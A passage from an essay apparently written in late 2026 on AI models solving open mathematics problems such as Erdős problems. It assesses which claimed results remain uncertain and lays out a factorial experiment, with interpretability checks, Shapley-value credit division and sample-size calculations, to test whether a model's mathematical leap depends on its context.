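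Gowers similarly guesses that models do best when the right approach is to try many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. People may still have an advantage where progress depends on what he calls a "nose" for promising directions. For example, if each of 12 steps offers ten choices, there are a trillion possible routes, but someone who can reject seven of the ten at every step has only 531,441 left. A fast model may not need to be so selective on small problems, but on problems with enough steps, the number of routes would exceed any compute budget.

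Gowers offers this as a guess, and some of his experience counts against it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. The model may have searched widely within those attempts, but he didn't have to keep prompting it.

Gowers also argued in August 2026 that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced more of a flood of results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The absence of a flood is therefore no longer evidence that the models lack a "nose", but the release doesn't prove that they have one, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much searching it took.

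His standard for a truly new method is much stricter than the definition of non-obviousness used here. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That solution far surpassed the earlier bounds with a method unlike anything he had considered trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do. By that standard, people can judge whether a method is truly new only after they have understood the proof and used it.

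### Which results are still uncertain

The evidence is strongest on correctness, since a computer has checked all five of Astra's solutions in Epoch's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 solved problems out of 68 by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. No model that Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. Later models may have been trained on these solutions, so solving those problems will be much weaker evidence of discovery.

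OpenAI's announcements are harder to assess. On 2 August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten results OpenAI had announced for Astra had been peer reviewed. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and hadn't disclosed how many.

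The First Proof project avoids selective reporting by choosing its problems in advance. Mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that in the second batch, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. Because the mathematicians had not posted their solutions, the systems are unlikely to have recalled them, but they could still have assembled solutions from published methods.

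Experts have had little time to study the October papers. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the proofs would earn a human author "an instant Fields Medal". According to the summary published with her article, some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the papers' "clever new ideas" but expects useful applications only if and when mathematicians understand them.

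The most famous claims are the least certain. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the mathematician's proof, produced with Claude, and OpenAI's apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, both still need scrutiny. Neither can count as a correct proposal yet, even if its method turns out to be original.

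Even after a computer has checked a proof, its origin may remain unclear. Bloom considers Astra's solution to problem 571 the most difficult of the five. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and he expects it to take some time to work out how the new proof relates to theirs.

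## How to test whether a leap depends on the context

To learn more about where an idea came from, an experimenter can give the model the same problem many times while changing what it can read, write and use. Comparing the success rates shows which parts of the context the idea depends on.

### Choosing the idea, the problems and the prompt

The experimenter should write down what counts as success before running anything. For the Erdős proof, the target might be "divide *n* by *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, or an equivalent rule under any name". Requiring the words "von Mangoldt" would miss a model that described the right weights without naming the function, while accepting any chain of divisors would count the method specialists had already tried. If an answer lists ten methods and one is right, only the method the model recommends should count, so that a model can't succeed just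 by listing many methods.

The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which condition each answer came from, so someone else should first delete remarks such as "as the hint suggests". A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a sample of its decisions. A second score, based on the earlier criteria for a non-obvious proposal, can record good ideas other than the target.

Choosing a problem because a model famously solved it biases the test, since the setup that happened to work will probably do worse when repeated. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested 32 software setups around Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require several facts. The best setup scored 0.284 out of 1 in the first run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. The experimenter should therefore leave the original success out of the data.

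The model also shouldn't have read the solutions. Suitable problems include unposted results like those in First Proof, and newly generated problems like the random equations that Brauer and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 Pro would still be suitable for a test on the Erdős proof if its search tool were removed, because its weights predate the published proof.

It helps to check separately that the model knows the facts that the leap requires. For their questions about one fact, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model stated correctly at least three times out of four when asked directly. An experimenter could ask in a separate conversation for the sum of Λ over all the divisors of *n*. If the model knows the answer but never proposes the new chain, it is failing to make the connection despite knowing the fact.

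The experimenter can reduce the prompt to a bare problem statement by deleting sentences until a specialist can no longer tell what the question is, then restoring the last one deleted. The prompt also has to state the required form of answer. The test needs more than one wording, because when Liu paraphrased the instructions for six setups in three ways, the rankings of the setups agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.49.

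### Sixteen conditions

The four independence claims concern length, information, written reasoning and tools. Two settings for each give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, for example:

| Factor | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No padding | 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text |
| Content | 2,000 tokens of neutral text | 2,000 tokens of relevant papers |
| Written reasoning | Answer at once | Up to 50,000 tokens of reasoning |
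| Tools | None | Search engine and code |

An extra condition without the neutral text shows whether that text has its own effect. The experimenter also has to block web pages that state the target idea.

Statisticians call this a full factorial design. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), it can estimate each factor's average effect and the interactions between factors, which are the differences between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Changing one factor at a time would take only five conditions, but it would miss the interactions. These can be large because one prompting technique may strengthen, weaken or cancel another, according to *TCARD* (2026).

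Liu tested every combination of five components: tools, planning, memory, instructions for structured reasoning, and prompts to reflect on each step. In the first run, the reasoning instructions lowered the score by about 0.07 when the model had only tools, but raised it by about 0.09 when the model also had planning and reflection. Much of this reversal may be noise, because the setup that produced the gain scored 0.254 in that run but averaged only 0.170 over ten runs.

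An experimenter can save money by running only a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did this for five changes to the design of a language model, using 16 of the 32 combinations. The disadvantage is aliasing, which means that the experimenter can't separate some effects from each other. With the usual selection of eight conditions for the four factors in the table, an interaction between content and written reasoning can't be distinguished from one between length and tools. The first is probably the most important interaction in the experiment, so running all 16 combinations or dropping a factor would be better.

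Finding a control for a hint is also hard. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a message with a copy whose words were shuffled to remove the meaning. This wouldn't work for a mathematical hint, because "Mangoldt the use function von" still reveals the method. A hint of similar length for an unrelated problem would be a better control, although it might mislead the model.

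Each run should start in a new conversation, and the experimenter should mix the conditions over time in case the company changes the model. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, should stay at its normal setting. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can even make results noisier. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so an idea that normally appears in 10 per cent of runs might never appear.

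Detecting rare ideas also takes many runs. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) collected eight responses to each prompt in an experiment on DeepSeek that treated prompt length as a separate factor. Eight responses may be enough to compare average scores, but an idea with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each response would be missing from all eight 43 per cent of the time.

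### Looking for the idea before the first word

If the model's weights are public, the experimenter can look for the idea at the end of the prompt with a lens and test its effect by activation patching. Apart from rounding, every run with the same prompt has the same internal states until the system samples the first token, so comparing successful runs with failed ones can't reveal a useful difference before then. The shared state at the end of the prompt may contain the idea as one of several candidates, with the random choice of tokens determining which one the model develops.

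A more useful comparison is with a second problem that has similar vocabulary but needs a different method. If the lens shows signs of the von Mangoldt function for both problems, it has probably detected only the topic. If the signs appear only for the original problem, the experimenter still has to test whether the model uses the representation. If it does, suppressing the representation should make the model propose the target idea less often without damaging its other mathematics. Copying the representation into a run on the second problem should make the model more likely to propose the idea there, even though it doesn't fit.

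A person or model interpreting the lens can also accidentally supply the idea. Brauer and colleagues gave a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a list of the 50 strongest tokens from DeepSeek V3's internal states at the filler tokens, and asked which numbers the model was reasoning about. On sums of two atomic numbers, the judge named both numbers in 82.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers replaced both numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named the true pair in 39.2 per cent of cases, presumably because the list also contained the names of elements. A judge who saw "prime", "log" and "divisor" might likewise think of the von Mangoldt function without help from the model. The judge should therefore also see lists from the second problem, without being told which problem each list came from.

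Once the model starts writing, the experimenter can record when the idea first becomes readable from the model's internal state and when it first appears in the text. If it becomes readable only after thousands of tokens of reasoning, that reasoning may have produced it. The experimenter can test this by removing or regenerating the earlier steps. Outsiders studying a closed model can only interrupt its written reasoning and ask it for a method.

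### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations for the same successful answer. The model may have recalled the idea from training, found it by internal computation before writing, built it up in its written reasoning, or received it from the prompt or a tool. Unless otherwise stated, each entry gives the expected change in the success rate.

| Change or test | Recalled | Found before writing | Built up in writing | Supplied from outside |
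|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text before the question | Possible fall | Possible fall | Possible fall | Possible fall |
| Bare prompt and no tools | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| No written reasoning | Little change | Little change | Large fall | Little change if the source states the idea |
| Filler after the question, with no written reasoning | Little change | Possible rise | Stays near zero | Little change |
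| Source altered to recommend another method | Little change | Little change | Little change | The model proposes the other method |
| Newly invented problems | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change with a suitable new source |
| Internal state before the first word | Contains the idea | Contains the idea | Doesn't contain it | Contains it only if the prompt does |
| Evidence against the explanation | Success on new problems | Success only after written reasoning | Equal success when answering at once | Equal success without the source |

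The first row is the same for every explanation, so padding a prompt with irrelevant text can't show where an idea came from. Under the first two explanations, the idea comes from inside the network, and testing the model on new problems is the clearest way to tell them apart.

A strong claim of internal origin is that the network reaches the idea from the bare problem before it writes anything. The experiment would refute this claim for a particular model and problem if the model almost never succeeded with a bare prompt, no tools and no written reasoning, but often succeeded when it could write. The model must also be able to state equally complicated methods immediately for easier problems, or the failure might come from the required form of answer. If the model succeeded only when a document named the method, and switched methods when the document named a different one, the idea almost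 certainly came from the document. Origins can combine, so real results will often not match any single column.

The experiment also needs comparisons whose results the experimenter already knows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes comparing two samples from the same model, which shouldn't differ, and making a change with a known effect. The experimenter could run the bare prompt in two separate batches, then add a hint that states the target idea outright. If the two batches differ significantly, something is wrong with the sampling or the scoring. If the hint doesn't help, either the scorers can't recognise the idea or the model can't use it, and the experimenter will learn little from the other conditions.

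### Dividing the credit

Suppose an experimenter tests written reasoning and rich context, with tools and length fixed, and gets these success rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Bare prompt | Rich context |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 10% | 12% |
| Written reasoning | 40% | 70% |

Both factors together raise the success rate by 60 percentage points. How much of this each factor seems to contribute depends on which one the experimenter adds first:

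- If written reasoning comes first, it adds 30 points (10 to 40), and context then adds 30 (40 to 70).
- If context comes first, it adds 2 points (10 to 12), and written reasoning then adds 58 (12 to 70).

The context therefore added 2 points or 30, depending on the comparison. Perhaps the model could make little use of the relevant papers until it could reason about them in writing.

Averaging the two orders gives written reasoning (30 + 58)/2 = 44 points and context (30 + 2)/2 = 16 points. The same answer comes from calculating the interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that neither factor produces alone:

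70 − 40 − 12 + 10 = 28 points.

Splitting the interaction equally between the two factors gives 30 + 14 = 44 for written reasoning and 2 + 14 = 16 for context.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they divide warming among several causes. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) proves that averaging over every order gives the same answer as splitting every interaction equally, for any number of factors. Both methods calculate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The four factors in the experiment have 24 possible orders, but the same 16 conditions provide all the numbers needed.

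Splitting the 28 points equally is a convention. They appear only when both factors are present, so no experiment can show that half of them belong to context. Reporting only "44 and 16" would also leave out the most useful result, which is that context barely helps without written reasoning. The experimenter should publish all four success rates and treat the split as a summary.

The division also leaves out the model's 10 per cent success rate with neither factor. It gives the network no share either, because the weights were the same in all four conditions.

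Shapley values are riskier when they are calculated from records of ordinary use. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) shows that they can assign importance to a factor that has no effect but is correlated with one that does. Long prompts usually contain more facts than short ones, so an analysis of chat logs might attribute the effect of the facts to length. A factorial experiment avoids this by varying length and facts independently.

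### How many runs are enough

With 50 dots as filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums of two atomic numbers rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. To detect a difference like this between two independent sets of answers, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test will report a difference 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test will detect a real difference of this size 80 per cent of the time. The result is

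*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.1665 + 0.1829) / 0.03² ≈ 3,050.

The experiment therefore needs about 3,050 answers per condition, or 6,100 in all. Brauer and colleagues had 1,500 questions. With independent sets of that size, they would have detected a real three-point difference only about half the time.

A test needs fewer questions if it asks the same ones in both conditions than if it uses an independent set for each. With independent sets, one may happen to contain more questions that are easy for the model. Asking the same questions twice removes this source of noise, and the difference between conditions then depends only on the questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other.

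With counting filler, 135 answers changed from wrong to right. Brauer and colleagues report a *p*-value of about 0.0005 from the McNemar test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. This implies that about 83 answers changed from right to wrong, so about 14.5 per cent of the answers changed in total. At that rate, detecting a three-point difference takes about

7.85 × (0.145 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,260

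questions, each asked in both conditions. That is about 2,520 answers instead of 6,100. The test has several versions, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary version and one called mid-*p* need fewer pairs than the exact conditional version.

In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference requires 969 paired questions. The example's assumptions imply about 730, but the calculation subtracts too little for the correlation between the two sets of scores. Both figures apply only if the experimenter can read the probability of the right answer directly, which removes the noise from sampling answers but isn't practical for a long proof.

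An experiment on a single problem can't gain from pairing different questions, but the differences it measures may be much larger. In the invented example, detecting the rise from 10 to 40 per cent takes about 30 runs per condition, and detecting the 28-point interaction takes about 65 in each of the four conditions. Detecting the rise from 10 to 12 per cent takes about 3,840 runs per condition. At $300 per run, the 10-to-40 comparison would cost about $18,000 and the 10-to-12 comparison about $2.3 million.

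Failing to find a difference between conditions doesn't show that a leap is independent of the context. One success in ten runs is not significantly different from four in ten, although the true rates could be 10 and 40 per cent. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10 per cent. To support a claim of independence, the experimenter should choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then test whether the real difference is smaller. If both conditions have a true success rate of 10 per cent, showing that they differ by less than five percentage points takes about 620 runs in each.

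More runs on the same problems can't replace more problems when the claim is about the model in general. Miller considers a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

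Several wordings of one problem also shouldn't count as several problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* groups the paraphrases of each question when it estimates the error. Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the estimate that treated every question as independent.

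Sixteen conditions allow 120 pairwise comparisons, and about six of these would seem significant by chance even if no condition had any effect. The program *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the results of all the comparisons, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance would preserve more statistical power.

### Where the test can go wrong

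Worked examples in a prompt are part of the context, even if the experimenter thinks of them only as instructions, and they can suggest a type of idea. If three examples use random processes to solve problems, a model may try a random chain on the next problem too. The experimenter should take examples from unrelated fields, use the same ones in every condition, and run one version without any.

A model with written reasoning turned off may still reason in its answer. For example, it could write "The weights contain logarithms, and a sum over divisors that gives a logarithm suggests the von Mangoldt function", which gives the reasoning before naming the function. Brauer and colleagues prevented this by allowing only a number or a letter as the answer. Describing a mathematical method takes more words, so the experimenter could require one short sentence that starts with the method's name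 or formula. The same limit should apply to answers given after written reasoning, or the two conditions will also differ in how long the answer can be.

Padding makes the prompt longer, but it can also separate the definitions from the question and give the model more positions to use for computation, so the experimenter should vary where the padding goes. The same padding could come before the whole problem, between the definitions and the question, or after the question. With an open-weight model, the experimenter could also mask the padding, as Du and colleagues did.

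A padding control can also leave out something the model needs. Liu found that prompts with two real components scored 0.198, while equally long prompts of meaningless padding scored 0.031. Liu concludes that the components affect performance through their content, not their length. But the padded prompts scored about as badly as prompts without the tool component, so they probably lacked the tools too. Keeping the tools and replacing only the other components with padding would be a fairer test of whether length hurts performance.

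Removing tools can change the task. In Liu's experiment, the tool component included both the search functions and the command for submitting an answer. Setups without this component scored between 0 and 0.099, and some may have failed because they had no proper way to answer. The tools' Shapley value of 0.177, by far the largest of the five, therefore partly measures access to that command. Liu acknowledges this problem, which an experimenter can avoid by keeping the submission command and removing only the search engine or the ability to run code.

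Tools affect which approaches are worth trying. A model that can run programs might test a thousand rules for dividing *n*, while a model that can't might look for a rule it can check by hand. If the target idea becomes rarer without tools, the tools may have supplied it, or the model may have chosen a different approach because it had no tools. Asking the model to commit to a method before it uses any tool would help distinguish these explanations, because a search engine or program can't have supplied an idea the model had already proposed.
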